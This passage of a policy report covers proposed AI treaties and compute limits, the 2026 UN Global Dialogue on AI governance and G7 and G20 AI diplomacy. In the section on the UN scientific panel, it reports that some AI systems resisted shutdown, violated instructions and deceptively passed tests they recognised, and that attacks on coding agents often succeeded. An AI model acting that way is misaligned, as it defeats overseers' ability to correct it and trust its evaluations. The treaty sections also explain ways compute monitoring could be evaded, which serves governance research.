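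No official body has adopted either proposal. CIGI published its paper while governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, which does not provide for a convention. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement for the United States and China, and concede that the political will for it does not exist. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration and advance notice of large training runs. There is no public sign that either government has used the draft as a basis for talks. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. The same month, Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) called for urgent work on international law to regulate AI.

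### Measuring a training run against the limit

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. This is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds.

Scher and colleagues use the example of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. An H100 can theoretically perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with low-precision 8-bit numbers, and a developer might achieve half that speed in practice. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations, the level at which approval becomes necessary, in 7.3 days, and the outright limit of 10^24 in two years.

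A larger cluster takes proportionally less time. With 1,600 H100s, a developer would reach 10^24 operations in about a week. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, which would take this cluster about 22 days. The treaty would have prohibited that run, which used about three times the limit. The limit is a tenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk.

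This arithmetic is why the draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Someone with a smaller group could secretly pass the lower threshold but would need years to reach the upper one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

The number of operations measures the size of a training run, not how dangerous the resulting model is. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

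### What an agency could inspect, produce or certify

Both treaties would need an institution to apply them. Proposals for an AI agency usually borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the physics laboratory CERN or the system for regulating aviation.

| Model | Could inspect | Could produce | Could certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Chips, data centres and training runs | Reports on whether countries comply | That a country has declared its large chip clusters and kept to the limits |
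| CERN | Its own models and experiments | Safety research, testing methods and shared models | Nothing, unless governments gave it a separate regulatory role |
| Aviation | The work of national regulators | Common safety standards | That a regulator meets the standards, while the regulator certifies individual models |

The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar agency for AI. Chips would automatically report to the agency and a national authority how much computation they had done. The agency would agree limits with member states and could lower the limits as training methods improved. Its job would be harder than the IAEA's in one respect, because enriched uranium has few uses, while most chips in a data centre do legitimate work. Inspectors would therefore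 need to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were.

European governments founded CERN to share the cost of experiments that few of them could afford alone, and it has no power over anyone else's research. In a Chatham House collection by Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues (2024), Elliot Jones asks what a "CERN for AI" might work on. CIGI's proposed laboratory would be much more restrictive than CERN, because nobody else could build the models in its third tier. This monopoly is meant to stop companies and countries from cutting corners in a race. A joint laboratory would be just another developer without the monopoly, but the monopoly would give it control of some of the most dangerous models in the world.

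In aviation, a UN agency sets common standards and audits national authorities, which certify aircraft and airlines. Under a similar system for AI, a British regulator might license a model, and an international body would check that the regulator had applied the agreed tests. The licences in CIGI's second tier would work similarly, though Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention aviation only as a partial model. This approach would probably be the easiest for governments to accept, because foreign inspectors would not need to see a company's code. But it depends on tests that give the same result in different countries, which the network of safety institutes is still developing.

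The UN has considered only the IAEA model at a high level. The Carnegie Council (2023), an American ethics organisation, noted in July 2023 that António Guterres had proposed a panel to consider IAEA-like oversight of AI. The UN's Advisory Body later decided not to recommend an agency at that stage.

### Could anyone verify the limits?

Critics often object that nobody could check limits on computing, because software is easy to copy and hide, and a training run looks much like other work from outside the building. Supporters reply that inspectors could track the hardware, following new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing them.

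Finding existing chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s from their size and power use. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. The limit of 16 is therefore well below the size they think governments can reliably detect from outside. Finding smaller sites would have to depend on domestic police, sales records and whistleblowers.

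Once inspectors had found the chips, they could check what the chips were doing by watching power use and network traffic, or by rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether it matched. Training also requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Secure monitoring devices inside the chips might take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the buildings, or operators would have to switch the chips off.

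Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can restrict frontier AI development in ways that independent auditors can check. The case is fairly strong for very large training runs but much weaker for the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. But four months later, the Athens participants observed that AI was already helping to improve AI. If running a model can advance research as well as training one can, inspectors would have to monitor a much larger share of the world's computing.

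### Cheating and the power of two governments

A country that stopped while its rival continued in secret could lose both its lead and its security. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They propose giving each government several ways to detect secret work by the other. The two would share inspection data, run their own intelligence operations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also call inspections of suspected sites, and the host country would have to give access within 24 hours.

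The rules for these inspections have a serious flaw. Each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Routine monitoring of declared sites would continue after a veto, and a refusal would itself arouse suspicion. But a veto could still keep inspectors out of secret sites, which short-notice inspections are meant to cover.

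Enforcement is also uneven. Under the draft, members could sabotage or bomb facilities where they had credible evidence of work on superintelligence, and other members would be asked not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that states would probably do this in an emergency anyway, and that writing down conditions could limit abuse. The threat might deter a small country, but neither the United States nor China is likely to bomb a data centre in the other, since both have nuclear weapons. The draft bases this power on the UN Charter's right to self-defence, which applies to armed attack, and many lawyers would doubt that it covers a training run.

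The council could also amend the treaty without the consent of other members. This concentrates power in two governments, and tracking researchers and chips could help either of them control its own citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse. They would limit abuse by restricting what inspectors may do and publishing more about their work. This reply persuades only those who think superintelligence is close. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would instead have a globally representative body decide how to handle global risks, which is fairer but likely to be slower.

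### Would poorer countries be locked out?

Limits on training would favour countries that already have powerful models. When MIRI drafted its treaty, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained above its limit, and their owners could keep running them. A country without such a model could not train one while the limit lasted. Countries outside the treaty usually could not buy AI chips from members, and even members would need approval from both the United States and China to buy the machines that make chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew complaints for similarly letting five states keep their nuclear weapons.

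The proponents offer access in return. Under MIRI's draft, members could use existing models, buy monitored chips and train specialised systems for purposes such as medicine. Aguirre's plan includes technical support for countries that join. The CIGI proposal also includes possible protocols on access to AI and on sharing the income from it. Its reasoning is that countries will find it easier to promise a share of the gains before anyone knows who will receive them.

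Access alone may not help much. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite figures showing 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. Poorer countries would also have reason to distrust promises of money, since negotiators dropped the $100 million fund proposed for the Global Digital Compact. If the restrictions took effect immediately and the benefits depended on later protocols, these countries would face the restrictions before receiving the benefits.

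### When algorithms improve faster than the limits

Computing limits weaken as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 3 × 10^24 operations in 2025 would need 10^24 a year later, which is the draft's limit. After six years it would need about 4 × 10^21, and a developer could train it on 16 H100s in three days without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone equalled about two years of this progress.

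An agency could lower the limits to keep pace, as Aguirre and MIRI's draft both propose. But if it also cut the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster by a factor of three each year, it would fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Inspectors would soon have to monitor consumers' computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

The draft would therefore restrict the research itself. It would prohibit work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. Countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) supports this reasoning, noting that progress through data and algorithms would continue if governments controlled only computing power, but it does not take a position on exactly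 which research to prohibit.

To enforce the ban, inspectors from the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a ban on publishing would face legal challenges in countries that protect free speech. The US government tried to stop a magazine from printing details of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the principle. Scher and colleagues also concede that a different approach to AI could be pursued by a few researchers with ordinary computers, who would be much harder to detect than a large laboratory.

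## The first UN Global Dialogue, July 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Resolution 79/325 gave the meeting the modest task of letting governments and others compare their approaches to AI. The meeting could not adopt rules, and its official record is a summary written by its two co-chairs. Speakers in Geneva proposed independent tests before release, limits on acceptable risk and shared incident reporting. None of these proposals is among the four areas of agreement that the co-chairs identified two months later.

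Sources differ on attendance. On the opening day Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, spoke of more than 170 countries and over 4,000 registrations, according to the transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants. The UN's later count of 163 national delegations, in its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is probably the most reliable, because some people who register never attend. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also gives 163 countries, with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations.

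### From 1,500 submissions to four themes

The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They began informal consultations in New York on 13 January, and the Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the Dialogue there on behalf of developing countries. Thematic, regional and online meetings followed over the next six months. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions, and over 500 of the submissions included a request for the process to continue after July, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site.

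The General Assembly had listed seven subjects for discussion. The organisers grouped them into four themes, which the United Nations published before the meeting:

- the opportunities and effects of AI, from economic to linguistic;
- "bridging AI divides", which covered capacity-building and open-source models;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of different countries' rules;
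- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

Governments discussed these groupings at a session on 14 May, where the EU commented on each one (European Union, *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had suggested grouping safety with human rights and transparency instead (CCIA, 2026).

The Dialogue paired safety with interoperability, the diplomatic term for compatibility between national rules. Interoperability interests every regulator and every company that sells abroad. It took up most of the theme's three hours and was the subject of both panel discussions, so speakers who wanted to discuss dangerous models had only a few minutes each from the floor.

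The United Nations invited governments to nominate a minister or other high-level representative to lead each theme, and other organisations to nominate someone senior. Nominations were due by 28 May, less than six weeks before the meeting. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, were chosen to lead the safety theme.

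Speakers from the floor signed up through the UN's website. In the safety session, the chairs alternated between speakers from governments and other organisations, and the microphone switched off when a speaker's time ran out. This gave organisations outside government a much better position than in the Global Digital Compact talks, where they had one separate meeting. But participants at a side event still wanted "clearer process modalities and selection criteria", according to *Governing AI Together* by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, civil society groups and academics.

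### What the ranking of priorities measured

Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The UN probably compiled this ranking by counting how many respondents in each group selected each subject. According to the submission form question reproduced in the OECD's response (2026), respondents could select up to four of the seven subjects as priorities "for urgent action" but weren't asked to put them in order.

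Such a count can make a small difference look like a disagreement. Respondents could choose both capacity-building and safety, as CCIA did. If 80 of 100 governments selected capacity-building and 75 selected safety, capacity-building would come first, even though three-quarters of the governments wanted urgent action on safety.

The category "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is also broad, covering both a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and a frontier model that can break into a power grid. Respondents who selected it may want anything from a voluntary code to a ban. They include CCIA, whose members would have to follow many of the possible rules. Because respondents chose to take part, the results may not represent the wider groups to which they belong.

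The ranking is reasonable evidence that governments emphasized capacity-building more than other groups did, which fits what their delegates said in Geneva. But it is poor evidence that governments didn't care about safety.

### The scientific panel on capabilities and control

The UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. The panel's 40 members had started working together only in February. They split into seven working groups and wrote the report in about six weeks. They briefed the General Assembly on 19 June (the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)).

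The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mainly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence of violations is accumulating. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the panel also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

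Engineers rarely have this kind of guarantee for any complicated software, and the lack of one does not mean that agents will disobey. The finding is more serious because accumulating cases show that agents already violate instructions some of the time, though they do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use or how much harm it would do.

Several findings concern the tests that most proposals for frontier models depend on. Advanced models can recognise a test and behave deceptively to pass it. Public test questions become less useful as models memorise the answers during training. Outsiders also have few ways to check a developer's results, because verification depends largely on what the company agrees to show them. One panel member told the safety session that the panel had documented 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines. Only the companies developing the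 systems had tested whether these worked, and they had done little testing.

The panel also wants evaluators to assess the model together with the tools it can use, the people using it and its surroundings. A model that is harmless in a chat window could do damage once a company connects it to the company's payment system.

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, gave delegates an example from cybersecurity. About three months earlier, a frontier model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that had run five million times without anyone noticing the fault. Another panel member cited studies in which attacks on AI coding agents already in use succeeded up to 84% of the time.

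Bengio said there was no sign of progress slowing, but that even scientists could not predict whether it would continue at the same rate. The panel also said that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it, a dilemma already set out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This dilemma was the main point of Le Poidevin's report for Reuters.

The 40 members had to agree on everything in the report, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Requiring consensus makes the warnings hard to dismiss as the view of a few pessimists, but it also means the report may understate risks that worried some members more than others.

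### No recommendations, and questions of independence

The panel recommended no policies because its mandate forbids it to be prescriptive. Bengio told delegates that deciding what to do "will be your role to play". Ressa also told the companies in the room that advising them how to respond "isn't our mandate".

The rule restricted the panel's report more than its members' own statements. Bengio, speaking for himself, called the present course "seriously dangerous" and said governments needed to correct it. The next day a panel member from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, told the safety session that governments should set a risk threshold and not allow the release of systems that exceed it. The panel could not have put that in its report. Members who speak this freely can be more useful to governments, but listeners may struggle to tell a personal opinion from a finding that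 all 40 members accepted.

The main public criticisms of the panel's independence predate the report. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, and Tony Oweke expressed doubts about the influence of technology companies. In Geneva, António Guterres replied in general terms that members were "independent of any government, any company, any institution". Ressa said that members had answered only to the evidence, and acknowledged that the panel included people from industry.

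Critics would reasonably ask for more than these assurances. The need for agreement gives some protection, because a member who favoured a company could not insert a flattering conclusion without persuading the other 39. That member could still refuse to agree to an unflattering one, though there is no public sign that anyone did.

### What the delegations asked for

Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the largest bloc of developing countries, and called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The Group of 77 (2026) wanted capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with voluntary funding to pay for it. It also wanted the Dialogue to lead to practical partnerships, and UN bodies to work together more closely. The statement supports safe AI, transparency and human oversight, provided that countries receive "concrete support" to put them into practice.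 It does not mention tests of frontier models, thresholds or incident reports.

Help for poorer countries need not compete with safety. A government without specialists gains little from a right to inspect a model, as Pakistan argued in the safety session. Its delegate said that countries unable to test AI would have to accept other people's assurances, so the capacity to evaluate models should count as part of safety. Pakistan did not oppose testing, but it complained that a few states and companies were setting the standards, partly through national safety institutes.

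China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on AI divides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026)). Zambia, speaking for a group of countries that promotes cooperation on capacity-building, asked governments to share risk-assessment tools and safety test data. This request was more specific on safety than any in the Group of 77's statement. Zambia also urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that violate international law, probably meaning sanctions or export controls.

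Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, delivered the European Union's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). He emphasised that all UN members were meeting on the subject for the first time and that having other groups there was equally important. Some EU members were more specific about rules. France wanted joint work on independent evaluation of models before release, and Lithuania promoted the Council of Europe's treaty. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, said governments must be ready to write binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short, and gave military AI as an example.

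The United States stated its position most clearly before the meeting. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes American opposition at the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue. In New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance and warned about "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

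Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, appeared to answer the American complaint that the UN was exceeding its mandate. Without naming any country, she told doubters to look at the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. The Charter allows the UN to discuss AI but does not settle how far it should go beyond discussion, which was the more important part of the American objection.

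The American and Chinese governments did not speak in the safety session, and neither did any leading developer of frontier models. The people who proposed rules there were therefore mostly addressing others who could not apply them to those developers.

### The proposals made in the safety session

The transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, contains these concrete proposals:

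- Independent evaluation: France wanted it before models are released. Latvia asked for independent testing of high-risk applications throughout their use, and Brazil for independent audits.
- A limit on risk: the panel member from CSIRO proposed that governments set a threshold above which nobody may deploy a system.
- Incident reporting: Costa Rica wanted countries to make their reporting systems compatible before the 2027 Dialogue. Latvia and the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology also asked for work on reporting.
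- Disclosure: Finlay called for developers to reveal more about their systems, and for outside experts who could check what they said.
- Red lines: Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wanted all countries to have a voice in drawing them up. It also suggested stricter standards for more autonomous agents, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars.
- Binding minimum rules: Bangladesh asked for legal obligations combined with ethical standards, and a Mexican academic for mandatory standards that would apply in every country.
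- Joint trials: Gill proposed linking countries' regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision before releasing them widely.
- Help with testing: Pakistan asked for shared tools and pooled expertise, and Latvia wanted every country to be able to take part in evaluations as an equal.

Nobody in the session proposed licences for developers, a cap on computing power or an international agency.

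Speakers made the strongest practical case for incident reporting. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said that if an AI system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere may not hear of it before the same failure happens to them. Latvian researchers had a similar problem while collecting text for a European language model. They had to remove millions of articles planted by a disinformation network and had no channel for warning other developers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said reports should record who was harmed as well as which model was involved, so that authorities can later offer a remedy.

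Costa Rica's plan for "minimal viable interoperability" went beyond incidents. Countries would first agree on terms, risk categories, documents and methods for testing in several languages. Later they might recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates, so a company would not have to repeat the same test in every market.

A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, said an attempt to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks had failed because the same word can refer to different requirements. In one international standard, he said, "transparency" means that a company can explain how its model reaches a result, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. Japan's representative was more optimistic, saying that officials comparing the G7's Hiroshima framework with one from Southeast Asia had found many more similarities than gaps. Both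 accounts can be right, since general principles are easier to match than specific record-keeping requirements.

The organisers had earlier asked participants to find a stranger and agree on one priority within four minutes. At the end of the session, they asked participants to write that priority on a sticky note for the co-leads. Bogantes and Finlay then gave their own conclusions. Both included independent evaluation and incident reporting, but neither mentioned the French request for evaluation before release, the threshold for deployment or red lines, so these proposals were already in a weaker position when the co-chairs began to write.

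### What reached the co-chairs' summary

The organisers had intended the theme sessions to produce "possible priority actions" for the co-chairs to consider, according to the United Nations. The co-leads reported to a plenary meeting on the afternoon of 7 July, and López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They found four areas of "emerging convergence", set out in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

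1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
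4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

The summary also records the main discussions, so a proposal missing from the four areas of convergence may still appear as a view that someone expressed. But later negotiators are most likely to quote the areas of convergence as common ground, and these contain nothing about testing, thresholds or incidents.

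On 21 September, Bogantes and Finlay (2026) asked for much more in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*. They wrote that companies should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds for what the systems can do. They also wanted developers to publish their safety protocols, and someone to monitor and report incidents after release.

The table compares what speakers proposed in the safety session with the four areas and with this article.

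| Proposal | Safety session | Four areas of convergence | Co-leads' article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Proposed | Left out | Requested |
| Capability thresholds | Proposed as a limit on risk | Left out | Requested |
| Published safety frameworks | Only a general call for disclosure | Left out | Requested |
| Independent assessment | Proposed | Left out | Requested |
| Incident reporting | Proposed | Left out | Requested |
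| Red lines | Proposed | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Licensing | Not proposed | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Limits on computing power or pace | Not proposed | Left out | Not requested |
| International agency | Not proposed | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Capacity-building | Proposed | Included, and described as essential | Limited to funding for participation |

Nobody negotiates a co-chairs' summary, so no government could have vetoed the stronger proposals that the co-chairs left out. They left some out because too few participants supported them. For example, only one speaker in the safety session asked for a threshold that would block deployment, so the co-chairs could hardly have presented it as a point of global convergence.

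This explanation fits incident reporting less well, because incident reporting had supporters from Latin America, Europe and Asia, and both co-leads included it in their conclusions. No public document gives the co-chairs' reasons. They may have judged that support in one session was not enough, or preferred points that the largest blocs had already endorsed. Capacity-building, which the Group of 77 emphasized, appears in two of the four areas.

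Capacity-building also had the support of UN staff and programmes. At the Dialogue, UN agencies launched an expanded online guide to their AI projects and training, although only 87 of the 623 projects they had mapped involved more than one UN body (United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). Guterres said more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a new training network, and promised recommendations for a global fund. The UN had no comparable programme for collecting reports about frontier models.

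Child protection fared better than other safety subjects. Guterres called for a pledge that companies would test any system a child can reach, under independent oversight, before deploying it. Ressa described a 14-year-old boy who died after months of conversation with a chatbot. The harm in such cases is easy to understand and no government wants to defend it, whereas people who want tests for whether a model might escape its developer's control cannot yet point to a victim.

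The co-leads probably used stronger language in September because they could give their own views in a magazine article, whereas in July they had to report what participants had said. The timing probably also contributed, since they were writing a week after several heads of AI companies had publicly called for slower development. Even so, they kept these rules separate from the steps they thought the UN could take at once: a formal route from the panel's findings to the Dialogue, a common baseline drawn from existing texts such as the Seoul commitments, and money to help people attend. They also wanted a few countries to pilot joint sandboxes.

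### Who could take part

El Salvador and Estonia are small countries outside the usual group of AI powers. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes their appointment to chair the Dialogue as an effort to move influence away from the Western states that normally dominate such forums. The appointment could not help researchers from smaller countries get visas or pay for flights.

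Geetha Raju, of the Indian Institute of Technology's Centre for Responsible AI, was due to present its proposal on incident reporting. She received too little notice to get a visa, so a colleague read her statement and explained her absence to the session. Finlay, who was chairing, acknowledged the problem. Several other registered speakers, including those from Botswana and Togo, did not come forward when the chairs called them, and no reason is recorded in the transcript. The UN had offered support for participation, and the co-leads' proposed trust fund, modelled on the one for the UN's climate panel, would make such support more secure.

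Poorer countries have interests at stake beyond attendance. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, cites a RAND estimate that American services received 93% of visits to the major language-model websites in August 2025, compared with about 6% for Chinese ones. Most countries therefore depend on models they have no authority over. Participants at the Global Network Initiative's event called finance the largest and least discussed part of the AI divide between countries. They also wanted safety expertise to spread beyond the West.

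Civil society groups asked the co-chairs for red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of these red lines appears in the four areas of convergence, though the general language on human rights reflects part of what the groups wanted. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* also asked the theme's co-chairs to reaffirm the role of the UN's human rights office, which the four areas do not mention.

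Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were "stepping through" the door together, but by the UN's own count, 30 of them did not attend. Countries that did attend could get a speaking slot more easily than they could get their views into the conclusions. Civil society groups could also speak, in turn with governments, but had no say in the final wording. Governments had no formal say in it either, though a chair would find a bloc of 134 countries harder to overlook than civil society groups.

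### Preparing for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the General Assembly's president appointed new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The UN's digital office will coordinate the meeting, a job that the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO shared for the first Dialogue in Geneva.

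South Korea has experience with frontier models, having co-hosted the summit where companies made the Seoul commitments. Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the UN's smallest members. Together, the co-chairs could help connect the two sets of priorities from the first meeting, though they will again depend on what governments are willing to discuss.

Civil society groups want the organisers to consult more widely beforehand, including at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy that is open to companies and campaigners. WITNESS, a human rights group that works on deepfakes, asked in Geneva for a working group on authentic content to meet before May. In the same session, Finlay warned against starting from scratch at each meeting.

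The scientific panel will supply new evidence in the meantime. It can publish short briefs on urgent subjects, as it did in September, and the United Nations expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel plans to have that report ready for the New York meeting, but resolution 79/325 does not require governments to respond to it formally.

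## The G7, the G20 and China's new organisation, summer 2026

The UN's Dialogue in July ended with a summary that governments had not negotiated, but three smaller groups agreed on texts that summer. The G7 adopted nine declarations at Évian in France in June. In July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and on 2 September G20 ministers approved the Carolina Principles in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Each host steered its meeting towards its own priorities. France wanted wider access to advanced models, China offered developing countries a new organisation, and the United States asked governments to regulate lightly. Very little in the agreed texts concerns the dangerous abilities of frontier models.

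### AI companies at the leaders' lunch

France invited AI executives to a working lunch with the G7 leaders on 17 June, the last day of the Évian summit. No earlier host had done this. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day* (2026). Executives from Meta, Salesforce, the French developer Mistral and several start-ups also came.

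Bitter (2026) points out in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the guests included the head of a leading AI company from every G7 country and from India. He takes this as a sign that the other G7 members do not want to depend on the United States for AI.

They had recent reason to worry, because on 12 June, three days before the summit opened, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. The company shut them down worldwide without warning. The Star reported that the models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and that the bar on foreign access was temporary. A European bank or hospital that relied on either model would have lost it overnight because of a decision its own government had no part in.

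Access therefore took up much of the leaders' session on AI, alongside cyberattacks and national security. President Macron said afterwards that he expected progress within weeks on opening the leading American models to more countries. Reports of a US-led coalition of "trusted partners" followed. Such a scheme would ease the immediate access problem, but the US government would probably still decide who counted as trusted.

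Macron also called for stronger international regulation of AI at the close of the summit, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. The leaders did not jointly call for this.

### What the Évian declarations cover

The most detailed commitments on AI concern children. Leaders backed products that are safe by design and suited to the user's age, such as chatbots that change their language when talking to a child. They also promised coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders wanted to move from isolated national rules towards a harmonised framework among advanced economies. The United States accepted this in June, less than three months before it asked the G20 to stress national sovereignty, so it evidently does not object to all common rules.

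Bitter quotes two passages from the leaders' texts that deal with models more directly. In one, leaders agreed to share data, "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models and algorithmic systems. In the other, they asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing "as appropriate" in light of recent developments in frontier models. The first commitment could eventually support independent assessment, because governments cannot easily rely on one another's tests until those tests measure the same things in the same way. But neither passage requires a developer to hand over a model or report an incident.

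Leaders and their guests also discussed AI infrastructure, incident sharing and the security of supply chains, which matter to countries that import nearly all their advanced chips. Digital subjects made up 47% of the commitments in the leaders' declarations at the 2025 summit in Canada. Their share fell at Évian, largely because leaders adopted many commitments on wars and the economy.

No public document explains why the leaders' texts leave out the Hiroshima process. The OECD's questionnaire can continue without the leaders' support, but a mention would have given companies another reason to take part.

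AI companies also made the G7 an offer on standards. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, responded on 1 July with a Brookings Institution article, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*. Enforcement would address the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, which companies could fail to meet without penalty. The G7 has no regulator or court, so its members would have to enforce a standard through national law or by refusing to buy from companies that ignored it. The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements with developers, and without American enforcement a G7 standard would do little to constrain most of the companies at the lunch.

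France used nine separate declarations to attract support from outside the G7. Partner countries could choose which to back, according to Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea attended as partners and sent representatives to the preparatory meetings. France invited Kenya instead of South Africa after Trump threatened to stay away if South Africa came.

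### China's new organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he warned delegates, many from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly" (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Twenty-nine countries signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened.

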